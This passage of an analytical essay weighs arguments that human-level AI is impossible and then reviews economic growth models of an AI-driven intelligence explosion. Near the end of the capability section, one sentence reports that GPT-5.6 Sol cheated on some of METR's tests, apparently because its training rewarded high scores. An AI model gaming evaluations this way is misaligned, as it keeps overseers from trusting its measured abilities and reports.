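Roli and colleagues have a better argument about search. A robot that moves at random might hit the engine block, tip it over or push it to the left, but it can't tell which of these brings it closer to an open coconut. Suppose the task takes four steps and one move in a hundred is right at each step. A robot that finds out only at the end whether it has succeeded needs about $100^4$, or 100 million, attempts on average. If it could tell after each step whether it was getting closer, it would need only about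 400 moves. The difficulty is real, but it lies in the number of attempts, which knowledge from elsewhere reduces. A model trained on descriptions of people cracking nuts with stones doesn't have to start with random moves. Roli and colleagues wouldn't count this as discovering a new affordance, because the opportunity was already in the program's ontology. By that standard, though, a person who has watched someone crack a nut doesn't discover a new affordance either.

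An experiment in electronics is also a fairly direct counterexample. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary program that wired up real transistors in many ways and kept the circuits that came closest to producing a steady oscillation. One circuit turned out to be a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as its aerial. Nobody had listed radio reception as an option, and the program had no category for it.

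Roli and colleagues discuss a different case, the simulation Avida, in which digital organisms evolved into parasites that lived off one another. They say this possibility was in the simulation from the start. That fairly describes a program with no outside input, but the radio signals came from outside the program. An algorithm with a closed set of rules can still take inputs from an open world. Many current AI agents do this when they read web pages that people wrote after the agents' training ended, or get replies that no programmer chose.

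Roli and colleagues also argue that AI systems are not agents, because their inputs determine their outputs and nothing they do comes from the history of their internal organisation. This description doesn't fit trained networks very well. Training shapes a network's weights, so two networks with different training histories respond differently to the same question. A system that keeps a record of its earlier steps also has a shorter history. Roli and colleagues must mean a stricter kind of history, probably that of a system that has built and maintained itself.

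### What matters to a living thing

They also argue that programs can't find affordances because programs don't want anything. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), which Vervaeke co-wrote, generalizes this argument.

Jaeger and colleagues start from relevance realization, Vervaeke's term for picking out what matters. An organism needs it to work out what the problem is before it can reason its way to a solution. They argue that algorithms can only solve problems that are already well defined, so whatever turns a vague situation into such a problem can't itself be an algorithm. They find relevance realization in every living thing, including bacteria, and like the enactivists they trace it to the way organisms keep themselves alive.

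The weak premise is that algorithms need well-defined problems. A process can follow precise rules at one level and deal with an ill-defined problem at another, as a brain does if its cells follow the laws of chemistry. A spam filter has the precisely defined task of making as few mistakes as possible on emails that people have labelled, but it learns for itself which of many thousands of words matter. A chatbot's calculations are exactly defined even when a user's question is vague. If you tell it that your kitchen smells odd and you have a headache, it may well ask whether you have a gas cooker.

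Jaeger and colleagues also describe how relevance realization might work. An organism sets competing strategies against each other and switches between them depending on its progress. They compare this process to natural selection and say it isn't algorithmic, because an organism's goals, possible actions and affordances create one another, so none of them comes first. But computers can handle mutual dependence. In the mutualism model of human abilities, for example, every ability depends on all the others, and a program calculates the levels at which they settle.

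Roli and colleagues also concede that programmers have modelled on a computer the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's diagram of the circular organisation of living things. As they explain it, Rosen claimed that any such model will miss some of an organism's behaviour, and that you could go on extending the model forever. That may be true, but an organism never gets through all its possible behaviours either.

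*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) lists seven abilities as part of general intelligence and argues that algorithms can't have four of them: using common sense, setting and adjusting goals, dealing with ambiguity, and creating new ways of representing knowledge. Jaeger predicts that language models will never set their own goals. They get their goals from training and instructions, whereas an organism tries to stay alive and "nobody told it to do so".

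Intelligence probably does not require this. A conscripted codebreaker chooses neither the job nor the codes, and we still judge her intelligence by how well she breaks them. People don't choose to feel hunger or fear either. The origin of a system's goals helps explain why it does something, not how well it does it. Jaeger's argument is stronger for work that involves deciding what is worth doing, such as choosing a research question. An AI system without goals of its own might always need someone to make that choice, though it could presumably learn a good deal about how people make it.

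Roli and colleagues consider the objection that experiments may be unable to distinguish true agency from a sophisticated imitation. They answer that their account explains more about organisms, including how they repair themselves. This is a reasonable answer for a biologist, but it doesn't help predict what AI systems will be able to do, because an imitation that behaved exactly like a true agent would be just as useful and dangerous.

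### Minds too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from mathematics. They first argued in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is impossible. The computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's, replied to it a year later. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, breaks their argument into steps, the most important of which are:

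1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human mind in software.
4. Mathematics can't model complex systems well enough to predict what they will do.
5. So AGI is impossible.

They use "complex system" to mean a complicated system that also evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states.

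Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, support the fourth premise with the idea of ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if the average over one case followed for long enough equals the average over many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters, a bet that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The expected gain is 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake. After 100 rounds with a starting stake of $100, the expected amount is about $13,000, but a player who wins half of the rounds has about 50 cents.

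Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic too, and that this undermines machine learning. Training reduces a model's errors on past examples, but the statistical guarantee that it will do about as well in future holds only if future examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no such guarantee in a changing world, but people don't have one either. The bet also shows that a lack of ergodicity doesn't by itself put a system beyond mathematics, since a line of arithmetic was enough to model the bet. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that real complex systems are nowhere near as simple.

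Rapaport's main objection is that "cannot" has two meanings here. It could mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully, or that no possible mathematics could do it. Only the second would make AGI impossible. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the second, and compare their thesis to the result that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. That result has been proved, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. They refer to "existing" mathematics and "known" models, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities for the view that the necessary revolution in mathematics won't happen. Rapaport also points out that a textbook on complex systems that they cite describes such systems as algorithmic. Their 2026 paper has the same gap. They claim in it that no machine will ever achieve AGI, but base this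 on models that are unobtainable "in practice".

The third premise is weaker still. Rapaport distinguishes simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from emulation, which also reproduces how the system does it. A pocket calculator gets the same sums as a bookkeeper without copying how the bookkeeper thinks. Most AI researchers would be satisfied with simulation, even if it were imperfect. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers can't offer that, and Rapaport would instead compare how many serious accidents the cars and human drivers have. He likens Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that nobody can get to the moon because no ladder is long enough.

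Landgrebe and Smith's own view of the brain seems to count against their case. They are strict materialists, and they write that the human brain can respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". So they accept that a physical system can cope with an open world even though nobody has a complete model of that world. They would answer that a computer, unlike a brain, can only run mathematical models. That is true in a sense, but a trained network can behave well without being an accurate model of either the brain or the world.

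Some defenders of AGI argue instead that the brain obeys physical laws and that a sufficiently powerful computer could simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that we would need to know the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles and everything that affects them. This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one path through an unpredictable world. But one path would be enough, because a copy of a person doesn't have to predict the world any better than the person does.

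### Dr. Ingenia's impossible task

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that the mind may be a computation. They claim to have proved that producing human-like AI by machine learning is nevertheless intractable, which means that the computing time grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could ever finish.

They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her program doesn't have to be very good. It only has to choose a human-like behaviour somewhat more often than a random choice would:

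$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $A(s)$ is what the program does in situation $s$, $B_s$ is the set of things a person might do there, and $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and the program must beat that by a margin $\epsilon(n)$. The margin may shrink as the complexity of situations, $n$, increases, but not too fast.

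The proof links this task to a puzzle in which you get a supply of questions with yes-or-no answers. You have to decide whether some short program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and you are promised that one of the two is true. The puzzle is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as difficult as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. But if Dr. Ingenia could learn from any examples at all, she could solve the puzzle quickly by training a program on the examples and checking whether it beat chance. So if no fast method exists for the puzzle, she can't have one for her own task.

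The flaw is in the words "any examples at all". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the problem starts with examples of human behaviour, but the proof uses arbitrary examples that some efficient process can generate. These could include the output of a code designed to be unbreakable. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players, for example, mostly make legal moves.

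If the proof worked, it would also show that no program can learn to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although programs have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which takes little more than averaging the brightness of their pixels. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, a method that fails on arbitrary problems may do well on those that arise in practice. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to natural images.

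Guerzhoy considers whether the proof might be repaired by arguing that, because people can follow all sorts of procedures, some of what they do may be as hard to learn as an arbitrary code. But people usually work through long procedures on paper, and learning gets easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, learning is impossible for the trivial reason that the information is missing.

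He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and van Rooij and colleagues are right that something possible in principle can still be hopeless in practice. Chatbots seem to meet Dr. Ingenia's low standard in everyday conversation, since their replies are human-like far more often than random strings of words. This suggests that everyday conversation isn't the worst case the theorem describes, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which is about how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex.

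### Two solved Erdős problems

Mathematics is a good place to test claims about novelty. Roli and colleagues say that a mathematician's insight isn't algorithmic. They cite Andrew Wiles, who described his work on Fermat's Last Theorem as stumbling around one dark room after another until he found the light switch in each.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set consists of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a run with a fixed budget, a pre-release model solved two of them. Unless the literature already contained unnoticed solutions, the model did something no mathematician had done. Its failures on the other 66 don't show much about the limits of algorithms, because people hadn't solved those problems either.

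This result counts against the claim that algorithms can only give back what people have put into them. It is weaker evidence about open worlds, because mathematics is closed in an important way. The axioms and rules of inference settle what counts as a proof, and people chose the problems. Roli and colleagues could say that the model merely made deductions, since they hold that every proof has a deductive structure. But Wiles's proof has that structure too, so they would have to explain what he did to find it that the model didn't do, or choose a better example of insight.

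### Which incapacities remain

Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests built from new, unpublished material will show that machines can't cope with "token sequences" (strings of words or parts of words) that are missing from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and even a training set of a hundred trillion tokens contains at most $10^{14}$ of them. Most of the possible sequences are gibberish, but many of the sensible messages that chatbots cope with are also missing from their training data.

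Landgrebe and Smith probably mean new kinds of problem, and the evidence on those is mixed. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles come without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra's score on them with the standard harness is hard to reconcile with a general inability to handle novelty, although it was well below what people achieve. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study that Landgrebe and Smith think already makes the matter obvious, tested reasoning models on increasingly complex versions of familiar puzzles rather than on new kinds of problem.

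Landgrebe and Smith's criticism of benchmarks is stronger. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, after an audit found signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. The audit also found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, including tests that rejected correct programs. Such tests make models look worse than they are, which is the opposite of the effect of seeing solutions in training. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible.

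They also wrote in their book that nobody could begin to collect the data for a network that responds appropriately to any conversation. By 2023 Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably responded this way, although he denied that it understood what it was saying.

The table sets the main incapacities that these writers named against the evidence.

| Claimed incapacity | Evidence | Does the claim still hold? |
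|---|---|---|
| Finding a use that nobody listed (Roli and colleagues) | The circuit that became a radio | No, if people supply the goal |
| Mathematical insight (Roli and colleagues) | Two open Erdős problems solved | Doubtful |
| Appropriate replies in open conversation (Landgrebe and Smith) | Chatbots usually manage, with lapses | Only if the standard is perfection |
| Coping with new kinds of problem (Landgrebe and Smith) | GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | Partly |
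| Common sense and ambiguity (Jaeger) | Chatbots often make sense of vague requests, but models also make mistakes that few people would | Partly |
| Setting its own basic goals (Jaeger) | Training and instructions supply them | Yes, but partly by definition |
| Producing and maintaining itself (Jaeger and colleagues) | People supply the chips and power | Yes |

The last two claims, about where a system's goals come from and what kind of thing it is, hold up best. Neither implies that the system is limited in what it can do for someone who gives it a goal, or that it will stick to that goal. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tests, presumably because its training had rewarded high scores. Jaeger could rightly say that this aim still came from outside, but the people running the tests hadn't asked for it.

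## Growth models of an intelligence explosion

An AI system that can do research could also do research on AI. Each improved system might then help to produce the next one sooner, so progress would accelerate. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

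Good left it implicit that the process repeats, as Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. But repetition isn't enough for an explosion. Suppose the first new machine is 50% more capable than its designer, the next is 25% more capable than the first, the next 12.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, yet none is ever more than about 2.4 times as capable as the original designer. The argument therefore depends on how large the improvements are and how quickly they follow one another.

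Nick Bostrom offered a formula for this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that in one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

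Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that Bostrom gives no units for any of the quantities, and that the outcome changes completely if recalcitrance rises with intelligence. He adds that Bostrom doesn't mention this possibility. That is a little unfair, since according to Thorstad, Bostrom concedes that computer copies of human brains might soon become hard to improve further.

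### The simplest loop

We can write the feedback as a single equation:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,S^k$$

Here $S$ is the system's capability, $c$ sets the pace, and $k$ determines how strongly current capability speeds up further progress. Suppose the effort in Bostrom's formula grows in proportion to $S$. If recalcitrance stays constant, $k$ is 1. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to $S$, $k$ is 0 and the system gains the same amount of capability every year. If recalcitrance halves whenever $S$ doubles, $k$ is 2.

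In the table, three systems start with a capability of 1 and initially improve at a rate of 10% a year.

| | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 9.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 0.5$ | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| $k = 1$ | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| $k = 2$ | 2 | 10 | 100 |

When $k$ is below 1, capability keeps rising but the percentage gain shrinks each year. When $k$ is 1, the percentage gain stays the same, so growth is exponential. When $k$ is above 1, the percentage gain itself grows, and capability reaches infinity in a finite time, which in this example is the end of year ten.

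Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to become infinitely capable. We can infer from the date at which the equation gives infinite capability only that the equation must stop describing the system before then. He also shows that the jump from exponential growth to infinity comes from the choice of equation. Replacing $S^k$ with $S \log S$ still makes growth faster than exponential, but capability never becomes infinite.

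A curve of this kind has already failed to predict world population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to historical population data, and it reached infinity in 2026. Growth instead slowed as people began to have fewer children, and the actual population is a little over 8 billion. Thorstad cites this case to warn against assuming that fast growth will continue.

The simplest loop would score poorly on the checklist for closed models. It has one variable, treats $c$ and $k$ as constants, and includes no outside inputs or reactions from people. It omits the chips, experiments, data, money and time that research needs. Representing capability as a single number is a separate simplification.

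### Adding experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. How much this slows down an explosion depends on how well more thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If research labour $L$ and experiments $E$ have equal shares, research output is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

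Suppose that both inputs start at 1, and that AI then raises research labour to 100 while experiments stay at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, output becomes

$$F = \frac{1}{\frac{0.5}{100} + \frac{0.5}{1}} = \frac{1}{0.505} \approx 1.98$$

A hundredfold rise in labour doesn't quite double the output, and even unlimited labour could only double it. With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of $L \times E$, so output rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 2, it rises about thirtyfold. The forecast therefore depends on the elasticity, which has to be measured.

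Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to the feedback loop, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the number of chips is fixed. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers. If the elasticity is above 1, the growing number of AI researchers can cause an explosion, provided that new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps research effort. An explosion would then be possible only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would have caused an explosion anyway. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

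### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in this period, and a company that can replace thinking with computing should respond by buying far more computing power per employee. For every 1% that wages rose relative to the price of computing, the companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, and on this estimate an explosion is possible.

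But researchers may learn little about large models from experiments on small ones, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments on models nearly as large as the latest ones. Models grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. The new estimate of the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

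Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of large experiments, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but this change moves the estimate below the critical threshold of 1.

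Giving teams of researchers randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power would provide better evidence, but it would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies could ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

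### Whether discoveries pay for further discoveries

If experiments turn out not to be the obstacle, an explosion still depends on how fast good ideas become harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an equation from the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

In this equation, $A$ is the quality of AI software and $E$ is now research labour. A larger $\beta$ means that ideas become harder to find at a faster rate, and a larger $\lambda$ means that extra researchers contribute more. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the quality of the software doubles the research labour. The equation then reduces to the simplest loop, with $k = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, that is, if the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$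 is above 1.

Much of this approach comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. In 2025 its researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson thought it quite possible that the ratio would exceed 1 once AI had fully automated the research. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then simulated what would follow. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

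Chan and colleagues rely on historical estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research, with central values of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. On average $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, so $k$ is 1.39 and each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress will be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

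The estimates are very uncertain, and two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. The average $\lambda$ is also strange because it is above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas models of this type usually assume that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. If we lower $\lambda$ to 1 and keep the same ratio to $\beta$, the conclusion still holds, but the 17 months become about 23.

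A more serious problem is that these estimates come from years in which computing power grew very fast. Some of the progress credited to better software may have been possible only because of that growth. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the true $r$ lower when the supply of chips is fixed. They also note that most estimates leave out improvements developers make after a model's main training, which makes the estimates too low.

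### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues model the feedback as a loop of three steps. More capable AI adds to research effort, research effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make AI more capable. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage rise in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the product of the three elasticities, adjusted for how hard new ideas are to find, is greater than 1, progress accelerates even if staff and chips don't grow.

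They set the return to research effort at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. From data on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), they estimate the step from efficiency to capability at about 6.5. For an intelligence explosion, the step from capability to research effort must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model one point higher on the index has to add at least 15% to research effort.

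Nobody has measured this step directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison using a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, when the benefit was still close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and controlled trials give good reason to distrust such self-reports. But they also expect the benefit per point to rise, since the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

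Whether we are still below the threshold depends on the estimate of progress used. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient every year, rather than three times. If everything else stays the same, that lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough to pass it. Another estimate they list, 2.5 times a year for the largest models, raises the threshold to about 18%.

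### Models that let the outside world in

Some models of an intelligence explosion include outside inputs. Whitfill and Wu include computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues add human labour, data and chips for training, and then the economy. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which improve AI further. This economic loop could cause an acceleration even if software progress alone were too weak to cause one. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others that includes hardware research and finds that fast enough automation could in principle cause an explosion even while some tasks remain hard to automate.

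These models have wider boundaries, but they still exclude some relevant factors. Cunningham and colleagues mention that local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, but no variable in their equations represents such opposition. This omission could be a problem in a model where progress depends on buying more chips, but it matters less for an explosion that relies on software alone.

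### More than one kind of ability

Explosion models can also treat intelligence as more than one capacity. In one version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" abilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. AI could therefore improve explosively at tasks with quick, clear results, such as making code run faster, while progress elsewhere remained slow. They consider this more likely in the near future than faster progress in everything.

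This version needs a weaker premise than Good's. A machine doesn't have to surpass people at every intellectual activity to speed up AI research, so someone who rejects the idea of general intelligence can still expect an explosion in the abilities that contribute to that research. Such an explosion would be little evidence of how well the machine handles an unfamiliar kitchen or a labour dispute.

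Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that they could, because it measures all research labour in the same units.

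An intelligence explosion requires both AI's capability and its efficiency to improve fast enough. If AI can do half of all research tasks, human researchers still have to do the other half. In Tadepalli's calibrated model, total research then rises at most about sixfold, even if AI does its half instantly and in unlimited amounts. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. If capability grows but efficiency doesn't, the same limited computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

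He expresses the speed of each kind of progress as a return that must exceed 1. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), based mostly on the growth of METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he randomly sampled each input from its uncertainty distribution, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases. It occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

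Tadepalli's model covers whether AI can replace human thinking but, as he states, leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so its 49% isn't an overall probability. If the lower estimate by Whitfill and Wu is right, the true chance with a fixed number of chips is much smaller. Tadepalli's result is more useful as a guide to what to measure, because knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove more of the uncertainty than knowing all the other inputs combined.

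### How long each round takes

Smooth growth equations leave out the time it takes to finish one AI system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If every generation takes six months and doubles capability, growth is exponential. If each generation instead multiplied capability by a larger factor than the last, growth would be faster than exponential, but capability would still be finite on every date, because only a finite number of six-month generations fit into any period.

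Growth can reach infinity on a definite date only if generations keep getting shorter. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a single year. Even small, equal improvements would then add up to infinity. In practice, something will stop the generation time from shrinking. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more, although developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Ord expects that explosive growth would probably end when the generation time can no longer fall.

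He also observes that many recent models describe an efficiency explosion instead of an intelligence explosion. They assume that AI can already do research as well as people, and they calculate how many copies the chips can run. He regards this as a kind of lower bound, because these AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. That seems right unless computing power is already limiting them.

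### Prediction needs data

Benthall examines the loop's recalcitrance. He argues that any system that improves its own intelligence must get better at prediction, and he lists four ways to do so. It can calculate more accurately, calculate faster, start from better assumptions or get better data. No calculation can be more accurate than a perfect one, and hardware limits speed. To improve its starting assumptions, the system has to learn something from outside, and to get better data it has to interact with the world. Rewriting its own program can therefore improve its intelligence only to a limited extent.

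Coin tosses illustrate the point about data. Someone who has watched 100 tosses of a possibly biased coin can estimate its chance of landing heads only with a typical error of about 5 percentage points. A cleverer observer can't do better with those tosses alone, and would need 10,000 tosses to cut the error to half a point.

Benthall shows that limits exist, but not that today's systems are near them. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2's basic training result by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That would be hard to explain if software had little room for improvement. But they also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, this example partly supports Benthall.

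Data are also harder to get in some subjects than in others. An AI system working on AI can change a program, run it and see the result, all within a data centre. In biology it has to wait for cells to grow. Benthall's argument is therefore weaker against an explosion in AI research, where the limit on data is again the limit on experiments, and stronger against the idea that the same system would quickly master everything else. New data also help only if a system learns from them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and up to July they had shown little sign of learning from experience.

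### Chollet and Yudkowsky on surroundings

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, made the best-known holistic objection in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is situational, meaning that a brain works well only with a particular body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions, so a better brain would soon run into other limits. Finally, science already improves itself, since discoveries help scientists make more discoveries, yet in his view it has advanced at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists has grown enormously.

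Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in the same year. He gave the standard reply to the no-free-lunch theorems, that the actual world is orderly enough for one kind of brain to do well in a great many settings. People have walked on the Moon, for example, although they did not evolve to do so. He also argued that differences between human and chimpanzee brains have led to an enormous difference in what the two species can achieve, although both have lived on the same planet with access to the same materials.

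Yudkowsky's comparison shows that brains matter a great deal, but not that they are enough. People had much the same brains 50,000 years ago and could not reach the Moon. Together, these facts suggest that intelligence and surroundings are complements, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. Chollet's first two arguments are in effect claims about this elasticity, applied to everything outside the brain and not just to experiments.

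An AI system wouldn't have to start where people did 50,000 years ago, because it can use most of what they have since written down. It lacks other parts of the human environment, such as laboratories and cooperative colleagues. Chollet's objection is weak when a program can produce its own environment. A few weeks before his essay, DeepMind had announced AlphaGo Zero, which became the strongest Go player in the world by playing against itself. The rules of Go were its whole environment, and it could play another game whenever it had the computing power. AI research is somewhere between Go and the rest of science, because programs can test many ideas by themselves but the largest tests are slow and expensive.

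Chollet's argument about science applies less well to a loop in which AI does the research. Discoveries in physics don't quickly create new physicists, but a more efficient algorithm immediately lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The rising difficulty of research could still outweigh this gain, and the ratio $r$ compares the two effects.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad's target is a strong claim, that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to assume for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to the human level. His objections concern growth:

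- An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics impose limits.
- Intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

He illustrates the search for ideas with Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18, and companies kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. Defenders of an explosion can accept this, since $\beta$ in their equations already stands for the growing difficulty. They claim that the supply of AI researchers could grow even faster, which the historical estimates neither confirm nor rule out.

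Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. In Tadepalli's model, this is the special case in which no research task can make up for a shortage of any other. If tasks can partly substitute for one another, the limit is higher. Even a tenfold limit would allow the pace that Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion, a year of progress in about five weeks, though it would rule out the version that Thorstad attacks. Physical limits also mean that growth has to level off somewhere, but that could be a little above human ability or very far above it.

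Thorstad's argument about computing power relies on games and scientific tasks, where exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings or weather prediction. But 400 extra points in a chess rating multiply the odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad asks his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon is one, although the same progress looks nearly linear on the ECI. This dependence on the scale weakens Thorstad's argument as much as it weakens forecasts based on treating a rising curve as proof of an approaching explosion.

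Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes the evidence that philosophers offered. David Chalmers had argued that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very beginning of the field, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. The newer models partly answer this complaint, because they use data from many years and include conditions that would prove them wrong, but they don't yet provide the strong evidence he asks for.

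### From better AI to new technology

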